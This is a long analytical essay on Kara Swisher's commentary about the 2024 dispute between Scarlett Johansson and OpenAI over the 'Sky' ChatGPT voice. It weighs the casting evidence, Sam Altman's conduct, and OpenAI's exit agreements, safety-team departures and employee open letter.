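# Kara Swisher on the 2024 dispute between Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI over the "Sky" voice

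## The dispute over the Sky voice and what the records showed

Kara Swisher, an American technology journalist, accepts that a different actress voiced Sky, the ChatGPT voice that Scarlett Johansson said sounded eerily like her own. She blames the dispute on Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His "behavior is the problem here", she said on 24 May 2024, according to Pivot's *Transcript for Scarlett vs. OpenAI, Nvidia's Numbers, and Guest Julia Angwin*. She also thinks the accusation stuck because people already saw technology companies as taking what they want.

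Swisher has covered Silicon Valley since the dot-com years for outlets including The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times. City Arts & Lectures (2024), a San Francisco series of public talks, credits her with founding the All Things Digital conference and the news site Recode. She hosts the interview podcast On with Kara Swisher and co-hosts Pivot, a twice-weekly podcast on technology and business, with Scott Galloway. Her memoir, *Burn Book*, came out in early 2024. Altman interviewed her about it on stage on 7 March that year, eleven weeks before she discussed his conduct on Pivot.

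### From the first approach to the withdrawal

In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voices Samantha, an AI assistant with whom a lonely man falls in love. Altman called it his favourite science fiction film at an event in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024), and that month he also asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) says they spoke on 11 September and that she declined through her agent a week later. On 25 September the company released five voices for the chatbot: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky.

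The two sides describe the offer differently. OpenAI said Altman wanted Johansson as a sixth voice alongside the other five. Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, reported that Johansson recalled an offer to voice the system itself. Altman told her that she could help consumers feel at ease with AI and that people would find her voice comforting. She turned him down for what she called personal reasons. Later in 2024, she told The New York Times that she had "actively avoided" becoming part of the conversation about AI, according to a summary of the interview in The News International's *Scarlett Johansson explains why she turned down OpenAI's chatbot job offer*.

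According to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, some users thought Sky sounded like Johansson as soon as it appeared. She did not complain publicly at the time. Altman approached her again in May 2024. Johansson says this was two days before OpenAI demonstrated its new model, while OpenAI gives the date as 10 May, three days before. The company adds that he was asking her to become an additional voice in the future, so he may not have expected an answer before the launch. He had not received one by 13 May, when OpenAI used the Sky voice to demonstrate GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation with little delay. Altman posted the single word "her" on X.

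By Saturday 18 May, the comparison had reached *Saturday Night Live*, where Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, read a joke about it that his co-host had written for him, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) recounted. Johansson had meanwhile hired lawyers, who sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made Sky. NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) first reported the letters. OpenAI says its talks with her team began on 15 May. Shortly before midnight in California on Sunday 19 May, it announced that it was pausing the voice.

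Johansson published her statement the next day. She wrote that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman "would pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine" that close friends and news outlets could not tell the two apart. She took his one-word post as a hint that the similarity was deliberate, and said OpenAI had "reluctantly agreed" to take Sky down after the letters. She asked for transparency and for legislation to protect people's rights in their own likeness.

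In her statement, Johansson accused Altman of pursuing a soundalike. She did not say that OpenAI had built Sky out of recordings of her, though many people took that from the statement. Some of the same-day coverage also went further than she had. Gerut, for instance, wrote that OpenAI had gone ahead with "essentially her vocal clone".

Altman replied within hours. He said that Sky's voice was not Johansson's and "was never intended to resemble hers". He also said that OpenAI had cast Sky's voice actress before it approached Johansson, and had paused the voice out of respect for Johansson. He apologised for poor communication, but not for the voice. At a conference later that month, he said he was sorry "for the confusion".

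### How OpenAI cast the voice

OpenAI published its account of the casting on 19 May 2024 and added more dates three days later. According to OpenAI, it hired independent casting directors and producers in early 2023 and worked with them to define the qualities it wanted, such as an approachable, warm and natural voice that "feels timeless". The casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors, then presented a shorter list to an internal OpenAI team, which chose the final five. Those actors flew to San Francisco to record in June and July. If those dates are right, the actress behind Sky finished her summer sessions about six weeks or more before Altman first spoke to Johansson.

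OpenAI had an incentive to publish a flattering chronology, but Nitasha Tiku examined the material independently for The Washington Post. Her 22 May article, *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, drew on documents that OpenAI shared, audio recordings, people who had worked on the casting, and the actress's agent. These sources supported the central claim that OpenAI hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices, but it did not ask for a Johansson soundalike.

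The agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client, said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to her. The agent also said the name Sky was meant to suggest something cool and airy. The Post reviewed brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and reported that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. In a statement the agent passed on, the actress wrote that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice". She added that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

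Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the newspaper that she had kept the group involved in the project small and left the decisions to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting and was not closely involved. Jang had also worked with a film director on the assistant's personality, and together they wrote a gentle refusal for users who asked it to be their girlfriend. In *Her*, by contrast, the assistant and its user fall in love, although many viewers found the assistant in the May demonstration flirtatious.

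### Cloning, casting and promotion

The public argument conflated three accusations that need different evidence. The first was that OpenAI cloned Sky from Johansson's recordings. The second was that it recorded another actress because she sounded like Johansson. The third was that it created the voice without trying to imitate Johansson, but then used the resemblance to sell the product.

On 20 May, Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) said a key question would be whether OpenAI had ever used Johansson's recordings "to train or shape" Sky. The Post's reporting is the best answer. If an actress sounds just like Sky in an unaltered voice test, nobody needed Johansson's recordings to produce the effect. Daring Fireball (2024), a technology blog, said it had suspected that OpenAI was lying about the actress, but concluded that the report seemingly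 cleared the company.

Acoustic evidence also suggests that Sky was not a clone of Johansson's voice. For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others were. That leaves roughly a dozen actresses who matched Sky at least as well as she did, and Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson. If Sky were a clone, one would expect Johansson to rank first nearly every time.

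The laboratory also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's. Sky's delivery was more expressive than hers in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech, while Johansson was a little breathier. The estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) was identical for both, but this is weak evidence of copying because different people can have tracts of the same length. Visar Berisha, who led the work, described the voices as "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported in June that a second check also found no match.

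This evidence can't rule out that Johansson's voice was in GPT-4o's training data. But it is very unlikely that OpenAI cloned her voice, since no evidence has emerged that the company used her recordings and the likeness has a simpler explanation.

The same laboratory result makes the resemblance hard to dismiss, though listeners differ on how strong it is. When Swisher played a clip of Samantha and a clip of ChatGPT on Pivot, she heard a clear likeness, but Galloway heard hardly any. Swisher partly explained the likeness by saying that a lot of "robot ladies" sound the same, with an uplifted, warm and slightly flirty delivery. If she is right, some of what people recognised was a style of performance that *Her* had helped make familiar, rather than Johansson's voice in particular.

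It is harder to settle whether OpenAI chose the actress because she sounded like Johansson. Everyone known to have been involved in the choice denies it. Murati told NPR in the week of the demonstration that she had needed to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison. A month later, in On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), she said that she had selected the voice, Altman had approached Johansson afterwards, and she and Altman had not discussed it. Jang thought the voices sounded nothing alike, though she granted that both were breathy and husky.

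OpenAI's defenders tend to read too much into the order of events. Because the company hired the actress before approaching Johansson, Altman cannot have chosen her as a substitute after Johansson turned him down. But someone at the company may still have had Samantha in mind from the start, found a similar voice, and later tried to hire Johansson herself. The casting criteria don't settle the question, since "warm" and "charismatic" describe Samantha and most other pleasant voices. NPR noted that nobody outside the company knew whether Altman had ever privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration. OpenAI said that he did not follow the casting closely and deferred to Murati. The testimony favours OpenAI, but most of it comes from the company's own staff or people it paid, and the Post saw only files that the company had chosen to share.

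The evidence about promotion is much less favorable to the company, and most of it comes from Altman's own actions. He had publicly praised *Her* and asked its star to voice his product. She declined, and he asked again days before the launch. He then responded to the demonstration with the film's title. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer whom The Washington Post interviewed, thought OpenAI would have to explain why it contacted Johansson two days before the launch if nobody meant Sky to sound like her.

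The post by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged the public to connect the product with a film whose star had refused to work with OpenAI. He had called the film "prophetic" about how people would come to use conversational AI, and he may have meant only that a machine one could chat with had arrived. That is plausible and probably part of the truth. But Samantha has no body in the film, so the audience knows her through Johansson's voice, and anyone who took up Altman's allusion would be listening for it. Murati told NPR the same week that OpenAI had not based the technology on the film, which suggests that Altman was acting on his own and not as part of a campaign. Swisher's complaint against him rests mainly on the post and hardly at all on where the voice came from.

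### No lawsuit

Johansson appears never to have sued. All-In Predictions (2025), a small website that checks podcasters' forecasts, looked for a filed case or a settlement in late November 2025 and found neither, and no report of either has surfaced since. In July 2024 she was still critical of Altman, suggesting that he would make a good Marvel villain (Berger, 2024, *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back, says OpenAI’s billionaire CEO Sam Altman*).

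Writers have since disagreed about whether the affair is over. The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025) treated the withdrawal of Sky as a victory for Johansson and her lawyers. Three months later, the legal commentator von Keitz (2025) wrote in *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?* that the issues "remain in dispute", which is true at least in that no court has ruled on them. The claim that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice has also persisted despite the reporting against it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked, angered* still described the episode as OpenAI's "impersonation" of the actress and did not mention the woman who had recorded the voice.

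A lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to hand over its internal messages about the casting, including any from Altman. Without one, the public record of his role in choosing Sky has changed little since the summer of 2024.

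## Swisher's case against Sam Altman's conduct

Swisher and Galloway recorded their discussion on Thursday 23 May 2024, a day after The Washington Post published its report on the casting. Swisher accepted the report because she trusted Tiku, who wrote it. She told Pivot listeners that Tiku was an excellent reporter who had been very critical of the industry, "so I tend to believe her reporting more than others".

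That is a sensible way to judge a story when you can't inspect its documents. A journalist with a record of criticising technology companies had little reason to clear OpenAI. But Swisher did not mention that OpenAI had chosen which files the reporter saw.

She also thought the casting sounded like "a great process". The Washington Post had described how Jang played the actors an AI version of their own voices and let them back out if the job made them uncomfortable. Swisher's one reservation was that OpenAI had asked for non-union actors, which she took to mean that it didn't want the union involved.

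Swisher also corrected her co-host, Galloway, in OpenAI's favour. When he said it would look very bad in court that Altman had asked Johansson and she had declined, Swisher pointed out that the company was working on the voice before Altman contacted her. Galloway thought a jury would care more about the request and the refusal.

### The listening test

Swisher and Galloway disagreed about two short clips. In the one from *Her*, Johansson's co-star asks the assistant its name, and Samantha says she chose it herself. In the other, ChatGPT acts surprised and pleased to learn that an announcement is about it.

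The on-air comparison was informal. Both hosts knew which clip was which and what the dispute was about, and each clip lasted only seconds. The clips also had an assistant talking playfully about itself, so a listener could easily mistake a similar manner for a similar voice. The speech laboratory's comparison is much better evidence that the voices were alike.

Swisher applied her point about "robot ladies" to Johansson too, saying that Johansson was acting in *Her* and trying to sound the way people imagine such an assistant would. So another actress could end up with a similar delivery without anyone telling her to copy Johansson. Swisher added that she could see why Johansson thought the voice was hers.

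This let Swisher believe both Johansson, who had good reason to be alarmed, and the actress behind Sky, who had used her own voice. Swisher could then blame the dispute on what Altman had done around the casting.

### What she accused him of

Swisher said Altman's "behavior is the problem here". He seemed to be "freelance roguing it", she said, because OpenAI had a process in place and he went around it. She added that he had contacted Johansson again just days before the launch and had posted "her" when the product came out.

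Altman's post is the strongest part of Swisher's case. As far as she knew, no document showed anyone else at OpenAI using the word "her" about the voice, and she called Altman's use of it "boneheaded". If Johansson went to court, Swisher thought, she would need proof that the company had wanted the voice to be hers, and the nearest thing to it was Altman's post. Although he wrote it after the fact, it was better evidence than anything known from the casting.

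The complaint that Altman went around the process is weaker. He first spoke to Johansson after the recording sessions, so he can't have disrupted the choice of Sky. He did interfere with how his staff had organised the work. Jang had left the decisions to Murati to protect the artistic choices of the director and the casting office, yet Altman was offering Johansson a part two weeks before the release. That is poor coordination, but chief executives often court celebrities, and few people would have minded without the later post.

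Swisher also wrongly said that Johansson had refused Altman twice. Johansson refused once, and NPR reported that OpenAI announced the new model before she and Altman could connect about his second request. Morrow made the same mistake in *Shocking*, an analysis for CNN, writing that a woman had rejected a man's request "twice".

In May, Altman asked Johansson to reconsider, then posted the title of her film while his request was still open. Because she had not refused again, the post looks more careless than defiant. That doesn't help him much, though, because her September refusal still stood and she had given him no reason to think she had changed her mind.

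Other critics accused Altman of a lack of candor, a more serious charge than carelessness. OpenAI's board had dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he was "not consistently candid" with it, but reinstated him within days. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* connected the Sky dispute to that complaint and noted that the company had never disclosed his approaches to Johansson.

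OpenAI added Altman's first approach to Johansson to its published account of the casting on 22 May, two days after she had made it public. The company had been in talks with her team since 15 May, so it almost certainly knew about the approach when it published the original version on 19 May. Swisher didn't mention the omission on Pivot, although it is arguably a better argument about conduct than Altman's post of a film title, which he could have written without thinking. A company has to decide what to leave out when it explains how it chose its voices. It isn't known whether Altman had any part in that decision.

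### Her two explanations

Near the end of the segment, Swisher tried to work out why Altman had pursued Johansson when the company already had Sky. She guessed that OpenAI had hired its actors, hadn't liked the result as much and had "wanted her". She immediately added "I don't know" and offered no evidence.

Her other explanation was that Altman had been acting on his own, but her two versions of it don't quite agree. Early in the segment, she described him as going around a process, which implies that he knew about it. By the end, she suggested he might have been travelling the world and not paying attention to what his staff were doing.

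It is hard to believe that Altman didn't know. His 2023 world tour explains why he missed much of the casting, but not what he did afterwards. If he asked Johansson to be a sixth voice, as OpenAI says, he must have known about the other five. By the time he approached her again, the company he ran had been offering Sky in ChatGPT for more than seven months.

There is also little evidence that OpenAI was disappointed with Sky. It released the voice a week after Johansson declined, then had its voice actors do more work for GPT-4o, and chose Sky over four other voices to demonstrate the new model publicly. If OpenAI's description of Altman's requests is right, he wasn't seeking a replacement for Sky, though Johansson's memory of the first offer would fit Swisher's guess better.

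Swisher didn't consider the simpler explanation that Altman probably wanted Johansson's fame and her association with *Her* as much as her voice. In the statement that Platformer quoted, Johansson recalled Altman telling her that she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives". An unknown actress couldn't have done that, however good she sounded. If so, nobody at OpenAI needed to be unhappy with Sky. This would also strengthen Swisher's complaint about the post, because it would mean Altman tried to use the association after failing to get Johansson's endorsement.

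### What Murati confirmed

Swisher had promised on Pivot to ask Murati about the voice. She did so before an audience at a Johns Hopkins University centre in Washington, in an interview released on 13 June. She asked Murati for an example of pushing back against Altman and suggested the Johansson dispute as one.

Murati told On with Kara Swisher that she had picked Sky before Altman reached out to Johansson. She said that choosing the voice had not been a high priority and that Altman "has his own relationships", and she called it unfortunate that she and Altman hadn't talked about it. When Swisher said that he was freelancing, Murati replied that "we weren't entirely coordinated on this one".

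Murati's answers support Swisher's main claim, that Altman approached Johansson independently of the person in charge of the voices. They also count against Swisher's guess that OpenAI preferred Johansson to its own actress. If the company had decided that Sky wasn't good enough, Murati would have made that decision or at least known about it. Altman may still have privately preferred Johansson, since Murati said nothing about his tastes.

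Murati also didn't say when she learned of the first approach, whether Altman told her about the one in May, or whether he had listened to Sky before he called Johansson. She didn't explain the post either. Swisher mentioned it but went straight on to ask about the public's fear of technology companies, and Murati answered that question instead.

Murati was not a neutral witness. She had chosen the voice, and any sign that she or Altman had been looking for a Johansson soundalike would have exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit. It also suited the company for Altman to have acted alone, because his pursuit of Johansson would then be weak evidence of why it picked Sky. Swisher's charge against him is therefore compatible with OpenAI's defence of its casting, and Murati could accept it even if it caused her boss some embarrassment.

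Murati was more critical of Altman later. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and Fortune (2026) reported that the suit accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of double-crossing Musk by abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. In May 2026 the court heard recorded testimony from Murati, who by then had left to co-found her own AI company. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had undermined her as technology chief, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

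A lawyer asked her whether, by the fall of 2023, she had perceived that Altman was not candid with her. After a long pause she answered "not always", according to courtroom notes in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). Yet in June 2024 she had told Swisher that she and Altman had a "strong partnership" and that she pushed back on him all the time. Altman first approached Johansson in the fall of 2023, the period the lawyer asked about.

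The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since a person can have a strong partnership with someone who is not always candid. But Murati was evidently holding back when she spoke to Swisher, and "weren't entirely coordinated" may have been a polite understatement. Her testimony can't settle what happened with Sky, because the complaints in these reports concern Altman's dealings with executives and safety procedures. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Altman won the case, as KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) noted.

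### Swisher's own relations with Altman

Swisher had known Altman since he was about 20 and running his early start-up Loopt. They discussed some of this history at their stage event in March 2024, which City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024) records in full. She had already retired from daily reporting when the board dismissed him, but she spent the weekend posting news about it on X and Threads. She said she did so because she was irritated by inaccurate rumours, including some about his personal life that she considered anti-gay.

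Swisher was friendly to Altman that evening. She told him, "I really enjoy talking to you," and hoped OpenAI would become the Google of this century and not the Netscape, the browser company that lost its early lead. She described his dismissal as a typical power struggle, a kinder reading than the board's. He was also doing her a favour by interviewing her about her new book.

Swisher also pressed Altman, asking more than once whether he was raising $7 trillion and saying he would eventually have to pay the owners of copyrighted work. Two months later on Pivot, she joked that he plays people like a fiddle, but later in the episode she granted that he was somewhat nicer and more reasonable than other technology executives. In June she told Murati that she liked him but also found him "feral and aggressive", like most people in technology, and that this didn't bother her.

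Vox Media, whose network carries both of Swisher's podcasts, had agreed to license content to OpenAI by the time of the Murati interview. Swisher told the audience about the deal and said that she owned her podcast, that the agreement didn't cover it, and that she probably wouldn't license it.

Swisher's closeness to Altman has continued to raise questions. Newcomer's *Kara Swisher* (2026), a podcast interview from April, discussed whether she had been too close to him during the board crisis.

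If friendship with Altman affected Swisher's judgement of the Sky dispute, it would most likely have made her too lenient. She treated his conduct as stupid, not dishonest, and didn't ask why OpenAI had been slow to disclose his approaches to Johansson. But her view of the casting rested on another journalist's reporting, and after accepting it she could easily have excused Altman along with the company. Instead, she blamed him by name, and three weeks later she raised the matter with OpenAI's chief technology officer in front of an audience.

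## What Swisher said the episode showed about OpenAI's culture

Swisher thought the conditions OpenAI imposed on departing staff were a bigger problem for the company that month than the voice. On 24 May 2024 she told Pivot listeners that "the worst story was this equity situation". She also mentioned the departures of safety staff, and said it had all been bad for Altman, who had "this image of niceness and reasonableness".

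Swisher's claim was about reputation. She did not say the Sky dispute showed that OpenAI was careless with dangerous technology. When she discussed the company's culture in June, she relied mainly on complaints from its own employees.

### The equity terms and the departures

According to Platformer's summary of Vox's reporting from the weekend before, departing employees had to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused would lose all the equity they had already earned. On Saturday 18 May Altman apologised and said the company would remove the threat to people's equity. Swisher said that further documents showed he had signed on to the terms, which she called "stringent and somewhat greedy", though she gave OpenAI some credit for backing down.

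Swisher was right to treat the exit terms as more important than the voice. They were a written policy for people leaving the company, while the trouble over Sky came largely from a few things Altman did. The terms also made OpenAI harder to judge from outside. The people who knew most about its safety work stood to lose a lot of money if they kept the right to criticise it, so their silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

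Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced on 14 May that he was leaving. He had helped lead the brief removal of Altman in November 2023, then changed sides when most of the staff threatened to quit. He said publicly only that he was going to work on a project that meant a lot to him. Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team under Sutskever, quit three days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

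OpenAI had formed that team in July 2023 to study how to keep advanced AI systems safe and obedient to human intentions. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, then disbanded it less than a year later and moved the remaining staff elsewhere. Altman and Brockman answered Leike with a long statement that, in Platformer's view, did not address his criticism directly.

Swisher named neither man on Pivot, and her summary was imprecise. She spoke of safety people "leaving and saying it's unsafe", but only Leike of the two complained publicly, and he criticised the company's priorities rather than warning about a particular product.

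### Damage control

Swisher asked Galloway what OpenAI should do. He said a company in a crisis should always acknowledge the issue, have the person at the top take responsibility, and overcorrect. Altman had come closer to doing this over the equity terms than over Sky, where he apologised only for poor communication. But withdrawing the voice was arguably an overcorrection if the casting was as innocent as OpenAI said.

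Galloway thought Altman should keep the case away from a jury. He said jurors would feel that technology companies had become too powerful, and that more jurors would be workers than shareholders. Swisher agreed and compared OpenAI to Ticketmaster, whose parent company the Justice Department was about to sue. Galloway guessed that Altman would announce standards, including a royalty for anyone whose voice was similar to one of OpenAI's. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have paid Johansson even if no one had meant to copy her.

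Swisher expected OpenAI to be "just fine" because it was "striking deals all over the place". Earlier in the episode, the hosts had discussed its agreement to license News Corp's journalism, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Her forecast was correct commercially. OpenAI's partnership with Apple came within weeks, and by May 2025 the company had closed a $40 billion funding deal, the largest private technology deal on record, according to the notes for the On with Kara Swisher episode *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025).

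### The employees' open letter

In early June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about advanced AI. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much because those cover illegal activity and the industry was largely unregulated.

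OpenAI replied that it had an integrity hotline and a safety and security committee. Swisher discussed the letter on Pivot on 7 June and pointed out that Altman sat on the committee (*Transcript for AI Antitrust Investigations, Nvidia Stock Split, and OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

Swisher thought OpenAI had pushed its safety people aside in pursuit of money and power. The company "started as one thing and it's become another", she said, and was bound to disappoint people who had joined the original version. It reminded her of Google, where many early employees had innocently believed they were there to help the world.

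But she had limited patience for the signatories. The employees had warned about a "reckless race for dominance". Galloway said that was what he looked for in an investment, and he told them to work for a regulator or a senator. Swisher said she had given several worried people the same advice. She added that anyone who expected a company like this to stay out of "the money game" must have grown up outside America. She had just spent an evening at Stanford with women who pioneered AI research, and she preferred their view that both the dreamers and the doomsayers were exaggerating. She would have put all of those women on OpenAI's board.

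The advice to join the government makes sense for engineers who want to write better laws, but it doesn't address the signatories' request. A former employee who goes to work for a senator is still bound by the confidentiality agreement. The letter's signatories were asking for permission to explain what needed regulating, and that explanation has to come before the kind of regulation Swisher wanted.

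### Murati's defence of OpenAI's safety work

Swisher sided more firmly with the signatories when she interviewed Murati a few days later for On with Kara Swisher. She called OpenAI a "mixed marriage" between people there to help humanity and people who "really like one trillion dollars", and told Murati she was probably somewhere in between. Swisher thought the company had kept arguing about safety and products because it had begun with both groups.

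Swisher set aside the equity terms, because OpenAI had apologised and corrected them, and asked whether employees shouldn't be able to voice their concerns. Murati said that debate was very important and people should be able to raise safety issues publicly. OpenAI had been open about the risk of misinformation since GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Murati found people's fears understandable, given that nobody had forecast such rapid progress. She said the company needed to "double down" on safety, security and its framework for assessing the risks of its most advanced models.

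Swisher then asked both why OpenAI needed stricter secrecy than other companies and whether Leike's charge was fair. Murati answered the question about Leike. She called him an incredible researcher, said she had worked with him for three years, and noted that he had left for Anthropic. She said his team had been only one of several safety teams, and that many other people at OpenAI worked on safety. She disagreed that the company had put products first. When Swisher asked why former colleagues would say so, Murati told her to ask them.

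In her fuller answer, she said people wrongly treat safety and capability as separate, with one having to get ahead of the other. She had come to OpenAI from the aerospace and car industries, where engineers follow established safety practices instead of constantly debating what safety is. She wanted AI to become similarly empirical. This included work on current products, such as reducing harmful bias and detecting misinformation, and research on keeping much more powerful models under control.

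Swisher persisted, saying that Altman had told Congress AI could cause significant harm to the world and had signed a letter about the risk of extinction, yet OpenAI kept releasing products, so people assumed it just wanted the money. Murati called that "overly cynical". She said staff had joined because of the mission and the company's record showed that it had released its models with great care.

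The record she cited was real evidence. OpenAI usually gave a new system to a small group first, looked for problems and then widened access. It was still holding back Sora, its video generator, from general release. But releasing today's chatbot carefully doesn't show that a company is preparing properly for far more capable systems, which was the superalignment team's job. Murati's point about the other safety teams also didn't explain that team's breakup or account for the computing power it had been promised, and Swisher didn't ask about either.

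### Newton's stronger claim

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, went further than Swisher. He argued on 20 May that OpenAI hadn't been the same company since Altman returned, and was now telling "a story about winning at all costs". He thought Altman's firing had discredited safety work inside the company because people wrongly blamed the safety camp for it. He treated the end of the superalignment team and the use of a voice like Johansson's as results of the same attitude.

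Newton called Sky a clone of Johansson's voice before The Washington Post reported on the casting. The dates are a bigger problem for his argument, because OpenAI released Sky two months before the board fired Altman. Any fault in choosing that voice therefore can't have resulted from Altman's return. Only the second approach to Johansson, the demonstration and Altman's post came after it.

The departures fit Newton's account much better, since OpenAI created the superalignment team before Altman's firing and closed it after his return. Swisher's "mixed marriage" can explain both. If idealism and commercial ambition were in conflict from the start, her explanation doesn't require a turning point in November 2023, although the firing could still have shifted the balance.

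### Whether the voice is evidence about safety

One argument for connecting them is that a chief executive who is casual about authority and disclosure in a small matter may also be casual about them in a large one. Internal safeguards work only if he respects them when they are inconvenient. Altman had pursued Johansson without coordinating with the executive responsible for the voices, and OpenAI then left his first approach to her out of its original account of the casting.

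Reporting since 2024 has strengthened this argument. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, which the magazine's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In a statement to the magazine, read out by the online news show TYT (2026), Murati said of what she had told the board before the firing, "Everything I shared was accurate." These are allegations by people who had fallen out with Altman or left his company, but several of them worked closely with him.

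However, companies control some decisions more tightly than others, and they should. An executive might well call an actress without checking with a colleague and still refuse to release a dangerous model without proper tests.

OpenAI also had a much riskier voice product at the time, Voice Engine, which could recreate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Murati told Swisher that the company had built it in 2022 and was still allowing only very limited use while it worked out how to prevent abuse. Swisher asked why OpenAI would make such a thing at all, but the limits on its use are better evidence of how the company treated a dangerous voice technology than anything about the hiring of an actress.

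The Sky dispute is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety culture. It is somewhat better evidence about candour and lines of authority at the top, which affect safety indirectly. Leike's resignation and the amount of computing power his team actually received are far more relevant to safety culture.

### What Swisher has said since

Swisher at first defended Altman. When the board fired him in 2023, she wrote, "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom she had blocked on X, recalled the remark in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* and said she had seen no legitimate reason for the directors to question Altman's candour. If that is a fair account, her complaints about his conduct in May 2024 were a noticeable change.

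Swisher still did not expect AI to destroy humanity. At a festival in May 2025, she said people who did were "not quite right", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). A dinner guest had told her that society was doomed unless she stopped Altman, and she had replied that this was the plot of *Terminator*. But she said technology leaders "don't care" about the damage they do to public trust, and she wanted elected officials to set the rules for AI.

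Later that month she interviewed Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, who had each written a book on Altman and OpenAI. They discussed how Altman had used the company's nonprofit status to recruit researchers, and whether its mission had changed. One chapter of her April 2026 interview with Newcomer is titled "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation." The producers may have chosen the wording, so it is only a hint that she had come to see his charm less kindly.

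Her comments after Musk lost his case against OpenAI were harsher. She told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist (2026) that everyone involved had seemed "petty and small", and that it worried her that such people ran companies critical to humanity's future. She didn't single out Altman, but she said that OpenAI isn't necessarily trying to help more people even when it develops medical applications. In 2024 she had described the company as divided between idealists and people after money. By 2026 she was saying that money mattered more than anything else to the technology elite generally.

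Altman describes his priorities differently. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

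## Consent, and why the accusation stuck

Swisher thought the Sky story spread because it was easy to follow. She told Pivot listeners that most people struggle with a complaint that large language models are stealing someone's copyright, but everyone understands a stolen voice. She compared Altman to Ursula, the sea witch who takes the mermaid's voice in *The Little Mermaid*, and credited the point to someone she called Amanda. She said people could laugh at the story or worry about it a little, but either way it put "a little meat on the bones of tech is stealing everything from us".

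### The Ursula comparison

Her argument starts from a suspicion people already had. By May 2024 authors, artists and newspapers had sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. These cases are hard to picture because a model learns from an enormous number of texts, and a reader usually can't tell whose work an answer came from. The Sky story was easier to picture because a famous woman had said no to a powerful man who seemed not to listen.

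The comparison also made copying a voice look like taking it away. In Disney's film the mermaid can't speak once Ursula has her voice. Johansson kept hers, just as a novelist whose book goes into a training set still has the book. The closer parallel is later in the film, when Ursula disguises herself and uses the voice to win over the prince. Johansson had similar grounds for complaint, since she said close friends had mistaken Sky for her.

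Swisher put the argument to Murati in June on *On with Kara Swisher*. She called the affair a real error by OpenAI, because "even if you didn't steal her voice", Altman had looked like Ursula. She said the true story was "a little less exciting" than theft, but the affair still summed up people's fear of companies taking things from them. She asked whether Murati worried about the image of technology companies "coming in and grabbing everything they can".

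Murati said she did worry about the perception. She thought that there was no "magical way" to build trust, and that OpenAI could only do the work and get it right, and people would see the results. She had not spoken to Johansson.

This is a reasonable answer about reliability, since people do come to trust products that work, but a weaker one about consent. Someone whose writing went into a model without permission has the same complaint however good the model is. Swisher moved on to election disinformation, but in the closing credits she joked that "Ursula, I mean Sam Altman" was stealing listeners' voices, even though she had just conceded that OpenAI didn't steal Johansson's.

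### Whether a false story can reveal a true pattern

Swisher's explanation of the story's popularity could be right even if OpenAI did nothing wrong in the casting, because people's readiness to believe a false accusation reflects what they expect of the accused.

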